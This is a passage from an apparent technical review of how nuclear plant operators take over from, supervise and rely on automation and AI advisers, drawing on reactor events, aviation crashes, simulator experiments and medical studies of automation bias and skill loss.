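Mascherona and colleagues assume that AI is in principle suitable for controlling the plant and analyse only the transfer. That assumption is hard to separate from the results, because the AI has to detect when it needs help, and it may do this least reliably in conditions missing from its training data. Like any STPA, the analysis gives no frequencies. The team proposes that developers show the risk is acceptable by dealing with the known causes, applying established good practice, adding safety margins and, where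 necessary, calculating the remaining risk. That calculation would need a credible failure rate for AI, which does not exist.

### Arkansas Nuclear One: nobody moved the switch

Mascherona and colleagues mention a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One in which control of the rods did not fully pass from automatic to manual. The NRC covered it in Information Notice 2011-02, issued in January 2011 to warn plants about poor control of the chain reaction. Beaulieu (2010), in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, circulated a draft of the notice that describes the event.

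On 25 April 2010, unit 1 was returning to service after refuelling. A calculation based on the plant's heat put its power at about 20%, but the neutron detectors read about 30%, so technicians prepared to adjust the detectors' signal to match the calculation. The integrated control system (ICS) used the same signal to position the control rods. The procedure required an operator to switch the control rod station to manual before the adjustment so that the ICS would not react to it.

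A technician told the operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual." The operator answered, "ICS is in manual." Nobody switched the rod station from automatic to manual. When the technicians reduced the signal, the control system reacted as if power had fallen and withdrew rods for about 38 seconds. Indicated power reached 49.55% before the protection system tripped the reactor. According to the draft, the operators did not have time to finish diagnosing the problem and act.

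The plant's own account, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010), puts the trip limit at 50%. Two of the four protection channels tripped, one on high power and the other on high coolant pressure. All the rods went in, and no other safety system had to start. Measuring two different quantities was useful because the technicians were adjusting one of them at the time.

These records support Mascherona and colleagues on the rods and the timing, with two qualifications. The "excessive power" they describe exceeded only the lower limit in force that evening and never passed half of the reactor's full output. The transfer to manual also never started, rather than stalling partway. The equipment worked as designed on a false signal, and the misunderstanding was between two people, who both referred to the whole control system when the procedure concerned one station within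 it.

A plant with AI controllers would have more systems that people could confuse in this way. Checking the rod station's switch and then naming the station in the reply would probably have prevented the trip. An interlock that blocked the calibration until the station was in manual would be safer still, because a second person does not always provide an independent check. At River Bend in Louisiana in 2008, an operator read out the wrong target position and pulled six control rods too far. A colleague was there to check each step but could not easily see the written plan, which lay on the operator's lap.

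People also transfer control by accident. In March 2019, operators trying to adjust their plant's electrical output mistakenly switched a voltage regulator from automatic to manual, according to NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*.

### Callaway: the reactor shut down without an alarm

The same information notice covers an event in which the need for action was much harder to see. On 21 October 2003, operators at Callaway, a pressurised water reactor in Missouri, were reducing power because of a failed electrical component. They tried to hold the reactor at about 8% power. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, was still building up after the reduction, and over the next half hour the coolant cooled by about 5°C. The operators then shut down the turbine. With less steam leaving, the coolant warmed up. The warming and the xenon together stopped the chain reaction, but the operators did not insert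 the control rods for almost two hours.

Lawrence Criscione, a former senior reactor operator at Callaway who later joined the NRC, reconstructed the times from plant data. His 2013 journal article is in the NRC's public records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:13 | Operators shut down the turbine |
| 10:18 | The chain reaction can no longer sustain itself |
| 10:39 | Power enters the lowest range, about a millionth of full power |
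| 11:25 | A detector for that range switches on and sets off an alarm |
| 12:05 | Operators begin inserting the control rods |

At normal power, temperature feedback helps the operators by steadying the reactor. Once the chain reaction produces too little heat to affect the temperature, that help disappears and the operators have to control the reaction directly. At Callaway, which had no AI, control in effect passed to the operators this way, without an announcement or a takeover request from a controller.

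One of their main instruments was also misleading. Criscione explained in a draft article, attached to the email exchange *May 27th meeting in Marty's office* (Collins and Criscione, 2011), that the power reading based on heat levelled off at 1.75%. Radioactive decay and the coolant pumps supplied that heat, so the reading stayed steady while the chain reaction died away.

The xenon kept the reactor shut down and the protection system still worked, so the reactor was not close to an accident. But xenon decays, and a reactor with its rods withdrawn can then restart. The draft notice refers to an earlier event in which a reactor restarted unexpectedly after operators put off inserting the remaining rods during a shift change.

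Accounts differ on when the Callaway operators noticed the shutdown. They testified in 2008 that they had known all along and had been busy with more urgent tasks, and the plant's owner still took that position in 2012. Criscione argues that they noticed only at the 11:25 alarm, 67 minutes late. He reports that the NRC's regional office told a Missouri legislator in 2011 that its inspectors had reached the same conclusion.

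While the notice was being drafted, Criscione formally objected in *Non-Concurrence Process* that it did not settle this question. He argued that plants needed advice about priorities and cautious operation if the crew knew, and about instruments and how to recognise such a shutdown if the crew did not. The NRC replied that what mattered to other plants was what the operators did, not what they thought. It also left out his suggestions about misleading instruments because it considered the instruments' role speculative.

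Stelzer (2010), in *NRC acts on request to reopen Callaway investigation*, reports that the agency declined to reopen the case and had not penalised the operators, since their procedures did not say when to insert the control rods. The published notice suggested that plants revise procedures and training so that operators insert the rods without delay.

That advice is sound whichever account is true, but the difference matters for the design of a handover, because a rule to act promptly does not help people who do not know they need to act. The crew's other activities during those 67 minutes make Criscione's account more plausible, although he produced much of the public analysis himself and had left Callaway under a settlement with its owner.

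Two events suggest that people notice problems when they have a definite expectation of the plant and see it behave differently. In a second Callaway shutdown, in June 2005, the chain reaction again died away after operators shut down the turbine. This time an operator tried to raise power by withdrawing rods, saw that the reactor did not respond, and reported the shutdown 18 minutes after the turbine stopped. At Diablo Canyon in 2009, a crew reduced power for two hours using an outdated plan. An operator caught the mistake because the plant was not behaving as it had in their simulator rehearsal. It is harder for a person who only watches a machine work to form such expectations and notice when the plant departs from them.

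### What the Halden experiment found

Researchers call a person who has lost track of an automated process "out of the loop". In 2009 the Halden project used its simulator to look for such lapses in operators. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, and operators stepped in when a system failed. None of them had worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

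In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe how the team screened the results for events in which a crew fell out of the loop. An expert watched each crew and pressed a button whenever it seemed to fall out of the loop or return to it. The team combined these records with measures of situation awareness (operators' knowledge of the plant's state) and task performance, along with video, simulator logs and interviews. The team treated unusually poor results as possible events. Experts reviewed these and judged 17 probable, compared with 127 cases in which the crew had stayed in the loop. They then examined the 17 more closely to identify the true events.

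Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected losses of performance were absent, but they do not give a final count of true events among the 17 candidates. The 12% obtained by dividing 17 by 144 is therefore not a rate of real lapses.

The result suggests that more automation does not always make takeovers worse. A 2002 experiment in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF also supports this. Automated procedures made routine work faster and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

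The design of the Halden study could also have hidden a problem. It varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios at the same time, and its search for lapses was exploratory. Operators who use a new system in an experiment and expect something to fail are probably more alert than operators who have supervised it for two uneventful years.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* questions whether such levels help designers of complex systems. Their doubt is reasonable for handovers, because a system's level of automation is a poor guide to whether its operators will get a clear warning and enough time. Callaway's crew may have lost track of the reactor with little automation in use, while Halden's crews mostly kept up with a highly automated plant.

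### Air France 447: the protection disappeared too

In one aviation accident, an alarm promptly alerted the pilots that they had to take over. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected with an audible warning. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and within about a minute the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

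NASA teaching material lists the crash alongside Three Mile Island as a case in which people could not cope after automation failed. The French investigators' final report, published in 2012, shows how the aircraft's behaviour made it hard for the pilots to take over. Without reliable speed readings, the flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall, so the pilots had to fly an aircraft that responded differently and left less room for error.

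The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid and the warning started again. The pilots also lost track of who was flying. One took control, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so.

A reactor trip usually puts a plant in a safer state, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. At Arkansas the operators had less than a minute and failed to diagnose the fault, but the protection system was still in place. Nuclear designers therefore have a strong reason to keep protection independent of any sensor whose failure would make an AI controller hand over to the operators. The plant's advantage over an aircraft is smaller after a trip, because the fuel still needs cooling and the crew may have to take over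 the cooling from the machine.

### Would the regulators' questions have caught these faults?

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise developers to work out how people or the AI will tell when intervention is needed, how the handover will work, and when and how control can return to the AI. They also want displays that support the transfer in normal and failure conditions, and training in recognising AI failures and stepping in.

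Some of these questions would have exposed weaknesses if they had been asked in advance. At Arkansas, control of the rods depended on a spoken exchange that nobody checked against the switch. At Callaway, the training just before the shutdown did not cover operation below 10% power or after the turbine stopped, the conditions in which the crew got into trouble. On Air France 447, the question about identifying the need would have revealed no problem, because the autopilot disconnected promptly, but the stall warning would have failed a serious review of the display.

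The list has no question about how many seconds a handover takes or how many are available. The regulators say elsewhere in the same paper that people may have less time to respond as an AI gains autonomy, but a developer could answer every question about handover and still propose the case in the first row of the timing table. Developers should have to state both times, which automatic protections remain after the machine hands over control, and how everyone can see who has control. Simulator tests could measure the time needed, as long as developers design for slow crews rather than the average one. Where even a good crew would be too slow, the system should switch to a conventional controller or trip the reactor without waiting for a person.

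None of these cases tests the return of control to an AI. Suppose a drifting sensor leads an AI to let the water level fall, and an operator takes over and restores it. If the operator hands control back before anyone has found the faulty sensor, the AI will start to lower the level again. The operator might do so because the level is normal and the alarm has cleared.

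## Whether operators rely too much on automation

An operator who hands control back to a machine because the alarm has cleared is assuming that the fault is gone. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking the evidence. Operators with this bias are a weaker defence against an AI's mistakes than a safety analysis might assume. Researchers broadly agree that the bias exists, but they disagree about whether failures do more harm as machines take over more of the work, and whether results from students in a laboratory apply to experienced reactor crews.

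### Errors of omission and commission

Stein describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose an AI filters alarms during a disturbance and wrongly hides the one for a leaking valve. The valve's temperature still appears on another display, but the operator doesn't look there because the filtered list shows nothing unusual. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, for instance by cutting the cooling water while the instruments show water boiling in the reactor.

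Errors of commission are easier to find afterwards than errors of omission, because a reviewer can compare each action with the advice that led to it, while an omission leaves no action to examine.

Experts make both kinds of error. In cockpit simulator experiments from the 1990s that Stein cites, pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted their other instruments and their own earlier assessments. Some had said that a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but they shut one down in the simulator. Asking operators whether they would follow bad advice is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will.

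Automation bias has also contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it independently. The comparison with control rooms is imperfect because Patriot crews had much less time to decide than control room crews usually have.

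Adding people to the crew doesn't necessarily help. In experiments cited by Stein, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but requiring people to follow procedures did not have the same effect. This is a concern for nuclear plants because they rely heavily on crews and procedures.

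### Why people check a reliable machine less

In this field, complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it is usually right. From the operator's point of view, this can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose checking an AI's recommendation takes two minutes. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, finding an error takes 40 minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. An operator who receives one recommendation per shift might work for five years before seeing a wrong one.

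Complacency is hard to reproduce in an experiment. In most studies, researchers have only a few hours with each participant, so they make the automation fail several times in one session. People often miss the first failure and then get better at catching later ones. Average results from these sessions therefore probably overstate how alert people would be after years with a reliable machine.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, list seven ways in which an operator and a machine can fail together. These include using automation when it is inappropriate, ignoring it when it would help, and interfering when it is working properly. The Three Mile Island operators interfered with automatic cooling that was working, so crews need to learn to recognise when a particular machine is likely to be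 wrong rather than to distrust machines in general.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The main dispute is about the degree of automation, or how much of the noticing, deciding and acting the machine does. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues argue that a higher degree improves performance and reduces workload as long as the automation works. They argue that it also makes performance suffer more when the automation fails, because operators have lost some of their situation awareness. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

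In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the lumberjack model by pooling 18 experiments. Each experiment varied the degree of automation and measured how well people did the automated task. Each also measured how people coped when the automation unexpectedly failed, how aware they were of the situation beforehand, or both. The results supported the model. With more automation, people performed better and had less work in routine conditions, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse with failures.

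Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. None of the four found a significant loss of situation awareness. With more automation, routine performance improved in one, got worse in another, and showed no significant trend in the other two. But some were so small that only a very large effect would have been significant. One had six participants, and another had three in each group. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, although the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

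Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, a working replica of a control room. The crews worked through versions of one scenario at four degrees of automation. They carried out a procedure by hand at the lowest degree, and a computerised procedure did progressively more of the work at the other three.

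The scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the computerised procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to close another valve to block the leak. A second fault and, later, a reactor trip each brought the relief valves back into use, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced the same problem again.

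Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the stuck valve, although the lumberjack model predicts that crews with more automation would handle it worse. Also contrary to the model, situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores (p = 0.01). The expected losses of performance also did not appear in the 2009 Halden experiment.

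### The argument over the nuclear experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. One was that the fault was in a valve, so the computerised procedure never failed. They wanted a test in which the procedure suddenly became unavailable, suggested a wrong step, or failed to report a critical condition. They saw no reason why people should get worse at managing faults when the aid designed to help them was working.

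Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use three aviation events to argue that automation can fail people without breaking down. In the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 in 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to reduce engine power too early during the landing. The throttle worked as designed but responded to a false reading, much as the control system did when it withdrew rods at Arkansas Nuclear One.

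Their definition is the more realistic one for a plant, but the objection still limits what the experiment can show about AI. The experiment tested how crews cope when a procedure stops, which makes it clear to them that something is wrong. When an AI adviser misdiagnoses a fault, its next recommendation may look as normal as the last, and the experiment can't show whether crews would notice the bad advice.

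Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open. Because the operators gave their ratings only after the scenario ended, they might also have understood by then a fault that had confused them earlier.

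Jamieson and Skraaning have replied that experienced operators continually update their understanding of the plant, and that the stuck valve was a recurring problem throughout the scenario. They had developed the questionnaire as a simpler substitute for eye tracking. In two earlier studies, eye tracking had agreed moderately well with a test that interrupts operators to ask about the plant, which supports eye tracking more than the questionnaire. The reported rise in situation awareness is therefore weaker evidence than one would infer from its p-value.

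Another objection was the small number of crews. If researchers had only counted how many of eight crews did worse with high automation than with low automation, even seven out of eight would have fallen short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). The actual analysis was more sensitive because it also used the size of each difference, but it could still have missed a moderate effect.

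In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they sought. The added data answer much of the objection about sample size, though a smaller effect could still matter at a plant.

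The operators' own ratings suggested the opposite. As automation increased, they reported working less well with it and feeling more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the question directly. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both explanations are plausible. But if skilled operators feel they are losing track of an automated system, a plant should find out why before installing it, even if their scores have not yet fallen.

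The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the model's prediction that automation helps when it works. It could still test the more worrying prediction that automation makes failures worse.

Other researchers later added that the crews must have expected a stuck valve after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that many crews still struggled. Some never found the solution, and others found it only late in a scenario. The task was therefore still difficult, but the crews were not facing a rare, unexpected failure.

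The evidence supports the lumberjack effect for people with little training who do simple tasks, but not as a general rule for reactor crews, at least when a procedure stalls because plant equipment has failed. The nuclear experiment also does not justify concluding that crews can safely supervise any amount of automation. The most important case for AI is wrong advice from a system that has long been right, and neither side's main evidence tests this case with reactor crews.

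### Idaho's experiments and automated procedures

Oxstrand and colleagues describe two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory that show how much the result can depend on the test. In the first, psychology students ran a simplified process with two product streams. One group worked by hand, another supervised full automation, and a third chose from actions that the machine proposed. A fourth group could hand any of four tasks to the machine or take them back (adaptable automation). In one scenario, a pump failed to start automatically and the participants had to control it themselves.

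Some researchers had hoped adaptable automation would avoid the lumberjack trade-off by letting people adjust their own involvement. In this experiment, it worked about as well as having the machine propose actions. The Idaho team warned that the students had little training and that the process may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

The second experiment added more faults and changes in operating conditions, and this time the lumberjack pattern appeared. More automation improved results in normal conditions but worsened situation awareness and results when something went wrong. Adaptable automation did better than the intermediate level in normal conditions but no better during faults. Oxstrand and colleagues called for further experiments with experienced operators in a realistic setting, because their own participants knew little about nuclear plants.

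Studies of automated procedures show that taking work away from people doesn't always make them feel less busy. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) compared two ways of automating part of an emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power. Under "management by consent", the machine acted when the operator told it to. Under "management by exception", it largely acted on its own, but the operator could intervene. The participants were students, each working alone.

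Participants rated their overall workload at 22 out of 100 with the first system and 25 with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But they felt significantly more time pressure when the machine proceeded by itself (28 against 19). They also responded about a fifth faster to a side task, which suggests that they had some attention to spare. The time pressure may have risen because the machine was now setting the pace instead of the operator. An operator who feels rushed may be less likely to stop the procedure and check a doubtful step.

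The same study compared the consent system with an earlier experiment in which crews of three students did a similar procedure without automation. Workload averaged 22 with the automation and 31 without it. The two experiments used different people and somewhat different tasks, so automation may explain only part of the difference.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator. Two high degrees gave the best overall results, including one in which the machine acted with the operator's consent. This result fits the less disputed part of the lumberjack model, that automation helps when it works. The result also suggests that asking for consent need not reduce performance much. But consent is a useful safeguard only if the operator considers each request,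 and an operator who has approved hundreds of correct steps may approve the next without reading it.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation because its actions are hidden, a better display might help. Designers call this transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" a machine, where operators can observe its goals and actions, from "seeing through" it, where it works so smoothly that they don't notice it.

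The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of the second kind. Its flight computers included a function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and Boeing designed it to work unnoticed in the background. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots had to diagnose what it was doing. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

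*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested the "seeing into" kind of transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two made ordinary automatic equipment more visible, including controllers, protections and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews performed better. In the third, an automated procedure took control of the plant while separate displays showed what it was doing, and the researchers did not find the same benefit.

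The third case is closer to an AI that runs a procedure or recommends a series of actions. The difference may arise because a display for a single controller shows something an operator can use immediately, such as which valve is moving or why one won't open. To follow an automated procedure, the operator has to read a second account of events while watching the plant. The experiments did not test this explanation, but they show that extra information about a machine isn't enough by itself.

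Evidence from other fields is similarly mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading design model, developed for military systems, under which a machine should show what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicted, but not always. Of the two studies that reported on situation awareness, one found small gains and the other found none. Researchers also applied the model in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether the weak results came from the model itself or from particular displays.

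### What wrong AI advice does to doctors

Medicine provides better measurements of how experts respond to wrong AI advice. In a 2023 JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which Stein cites, 457 clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. They then received advice from an ordinary AI model in some cases, and in others from a model that was deliberately biased, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the AI.

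| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to biased advice, and that difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians evidently could not use the highlighted X-rays to recognise most of the bad advice. These were simple image explanations, whereas a modern language model can give detailed reasons in words. Such reasons would help if they contained facts the user could check, but a fluent argument could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

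Stein says the harm from biased AI was more than three times the benefit from accurate AI, which is correct only for advice without explanations. With explanations, the harm was about twice the benefit. These figures imply that, without explanations, the AI would lower average accuracy if more than about 20% of cases received biased advice (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.2). With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%.

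Those limits are much too loose for a control room. The clinicians were wrong in 27% of cases without help, so a fairly weak AI could improve their results, but a crew that rarely misdiagnoses a disturbance has much less to gain.

Other medical studies that Stein cites found that automated advice can help or mislead clinicians. In a trial with chest pain cases, help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when researchers gave them deliberately wrong computer readings of heart tracings. In several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. Experience made such errors less common but did not eliminate them.

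A nuclear crew has some protection that these clinicians lacked, because it can watch the plant respond to an action, compare several instruments and follow a written procedure. But many of the clinicians had no emergency to handle and no alarms competing for their attention, as a crew might. The medical percentages should not be used directly in a nuclear risk calculation, but they make it reasonable to assume that some licensed operators will follow wrong AI advice even when they have the information to reject it.

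### An adviser that estimates the operator's workload

In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe an AI adviser that estimates how busy and error-prone an operator is, then limits its own actions accordingly. They designed it for digital control rooms, where operators have to navigate many screens.

The system first uses a neural network to identify the fault from plant data. Another program matches the written emergency procedure to the buttons and displays the operator will need. A simulated operator, based on a psychological model of attention, memory and movement, then works through the same steps to estimate how long they will take. Meanwhile, a language model estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as stress and task difficulty.

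The time estimate is a range, because people work at different speeds. If the simulated operator typically needs 10 minutes, the spread that Xiao and colleagues use gives a real operator about a 7% chance of taking longer than 15 minutes and less than a 1% chance of taking longer than 20. The system should therefore rate the task as much riskier if the plant allows 15 minutes than if it allows 20.

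A final program, the "Governance Safety Gate", combines the estimates. When the risk is low, it may let the system help the operator move between screens. When the risk is high, the system can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and a person must approve each action.

This gate stops the AI from acting alone when the operator is struggling, but it does little to reduce automation bias. It estimates the chance that the operator will make a mistake but not the chance that the AI's suggestion is wrong. It also relies on human approval when the operator is overloaded and least able to check a suggestion. For a high-risk action, a simple independent check of the plant's pressure or temperature would be a better safeguard than another request for approval.

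Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using a reactor shutdown procedure. They report recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Six may be correct, because they report about three hours of data, and three people working for 20 to 40 minutes each would have produced at most two. The participants also circled each action on a paper card before doing it and crossed it out afterwards. According to the researchers, this effectively eliminated skipped steps.

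The system estimated that one of three operator roles would carry far more of the workload than the others, and participants' questionnaire responses showed the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues also report that the simulated operator's times closely matched recordings of real cursor movements. These results support the system's workload model on one task. They include no trial in which the AI gave wrong advice and the gate had to stop it, so they don't show whether the system can restrain unsafe recommendations as designed.

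The language model's risk analysis may also be too slow. It can take up to 150 seconds for a complex scenario, long enough for the plant and the operator's workload to change. Xiao and colleagues list faster processing as a next step, along with eye tracking and other physical measurements of the operator.

Measuring situation awareness in real time is also difficult. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, trained a neural network to predict how operators would rate their own situation awareness, with an average error of 13.8%. But operators who have lost track of the plant without realising it may rate themselves highly, and a network trained on their ratings could also overestimate their awareness.

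To test for automation bias directly, researchers would let crews work with a reliable AI adviser for a long time, then have it misdiagnose one disturbance without warning. A crew can be surprised only once, so the study would need many crews. If 10% of crews without the adviser misdiagnosed the disturbance, compared with 40% of crews given the wrong advice, researchers would need about 32 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many for a single research simulator would be hard, but US plants already train their crews on simulators and could run the test together.

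## Whether automation erodes operators' skills

To reject an AI's wrong diagnosis, an operator must make a better one, which takes skill as well as alertness. If the AI has done most of the diagnosing for years, the operator may have lost that skill or never acquired it. Researchers have measured such losses in pilots and doctors, who get practice at work in different ways from reactor operators.

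### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating industrial plants can erode operators' skills, with examples from aircraft. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including the rare and difficult ones, but lose the routine work that gave them practice. When the automation fails, an operator who has mostly been watching has to control a plant that is probably behaving strangely, which takes more skill than an ordinary shift.

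Manual control is one of the skills Bainbridge distinguishes. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and keeps correcting. An expert who is out of practice starts to perform like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether swings in the process come from a plant fault or clumsy control.

Diagnosis is a different skill that depends on knowing how the plant behaves. People recall most easily what they use often, and they remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they apply it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training because it gives operators the least practice.

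The argument that automation erodes operators' skills depends on unused skills fading fast enough to matter and on people getting most of their practice from live work. The first assumption has some support, but the second is doubtful for reactor operators.

### How fast different skills fade

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the next step and recognising abnormal situations.

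In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different aids switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Flying by hand, they mostly kept to their course, speed and altitude, although only two of them ever practised without all the aids. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error, such as taking the wrong heading or descending too low.

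The researchers also disabled the automatic fault warnings and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of the pilot lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Twelve still followed it until they were more than 300 feet (about 90 metres) from their assigned altitude. Five pilots, all among these twelve, showed no sign of checking the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit.

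The pilots had learned to fly and navigate by hand early in their careers, but the study included no measurements of their skill at that time, so it can't show how much they had lost. They also flew without the advice a copilot would normally give. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep a skill by closely following what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish the cause.

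Manual skill can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. The two studies may not conflict, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while an average deviation score also reflects small losses of skill. But the long-haul pilots' lower accuracy could come from flying less often as well as from automation.

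Asking people about their own skills is a poor substitute for testing them. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

The loss of diagnostic skill is the greater concern for a reactor. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, need a reliable automatic response. Protection systems provide that response, so the operators' main job is to work out what is wrong over the following minutes and hours.

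### What reactor operators already practise

Unlike airline pilots, who get much of their practice from flying, reactor operators have never had much live practice with emergencies. Emergencies are rare, so operators learn to handle them on simulators.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, few plants had a simulator, and those in use often differed from the control room where the trainees would work. Hall and colleagues report that some instructors didn't know the plant's own operations, and that written procedures sometimes didn't fit the simulation. After the accident, the NRC required trainees to pass a simulator exam to get a licence. It also introduced regular audits of instructors and lesson plans, and put more emphasis on teamwork. An industry standard, revised five times since 1979, sets out what a control room simulator must be able to do.

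For decades, NRC rules have required licensed operators to requalify by repeating a training programme at least every two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. US crews commonly spend one week in every five or six in training, while airline pilots typically return to a simulator once or twice a year.

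If live work were automated, reactor operators would therefore lose much less practice at some tasks than at others. The table uses invented figures for how often one operator does each task in a year, and assumes automation takes over all the live work.

| Task | Times done live | Times done on a simulator | Practice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a large coolant leak | 0 | 4 | None |
| Bring the reactor up to power | 1 | 2 | 33% |
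| Adjust the feedwater flow by hand | 50 | 4 | 93% |

Bainbridge's argument thus applies least to major emergencies and most to ordinary adjustments. Those adjustments still matter, because operators learn from them how the plant normally responds. At Callaway in 2005 and Diablo Canyon in 2009, operators noticed a problem because the plant wasn't behaving as they expected.

Plants are likely to automate more of this ordinary work. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review sponsored by the NRC, reports that designers now use automation more in normal operations such as start-up. One reason is that labour makes up more than half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs. The rule on quarterly shifts would not make up for the practice operators lose, since they could probably meet it by watching the automation.

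### What simulators leave out

Instructors can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge points out that even if a fault is predictable, nobody may know how the plant would behave if that fault has never happened. Training therefore has to include general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Bainbridge found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

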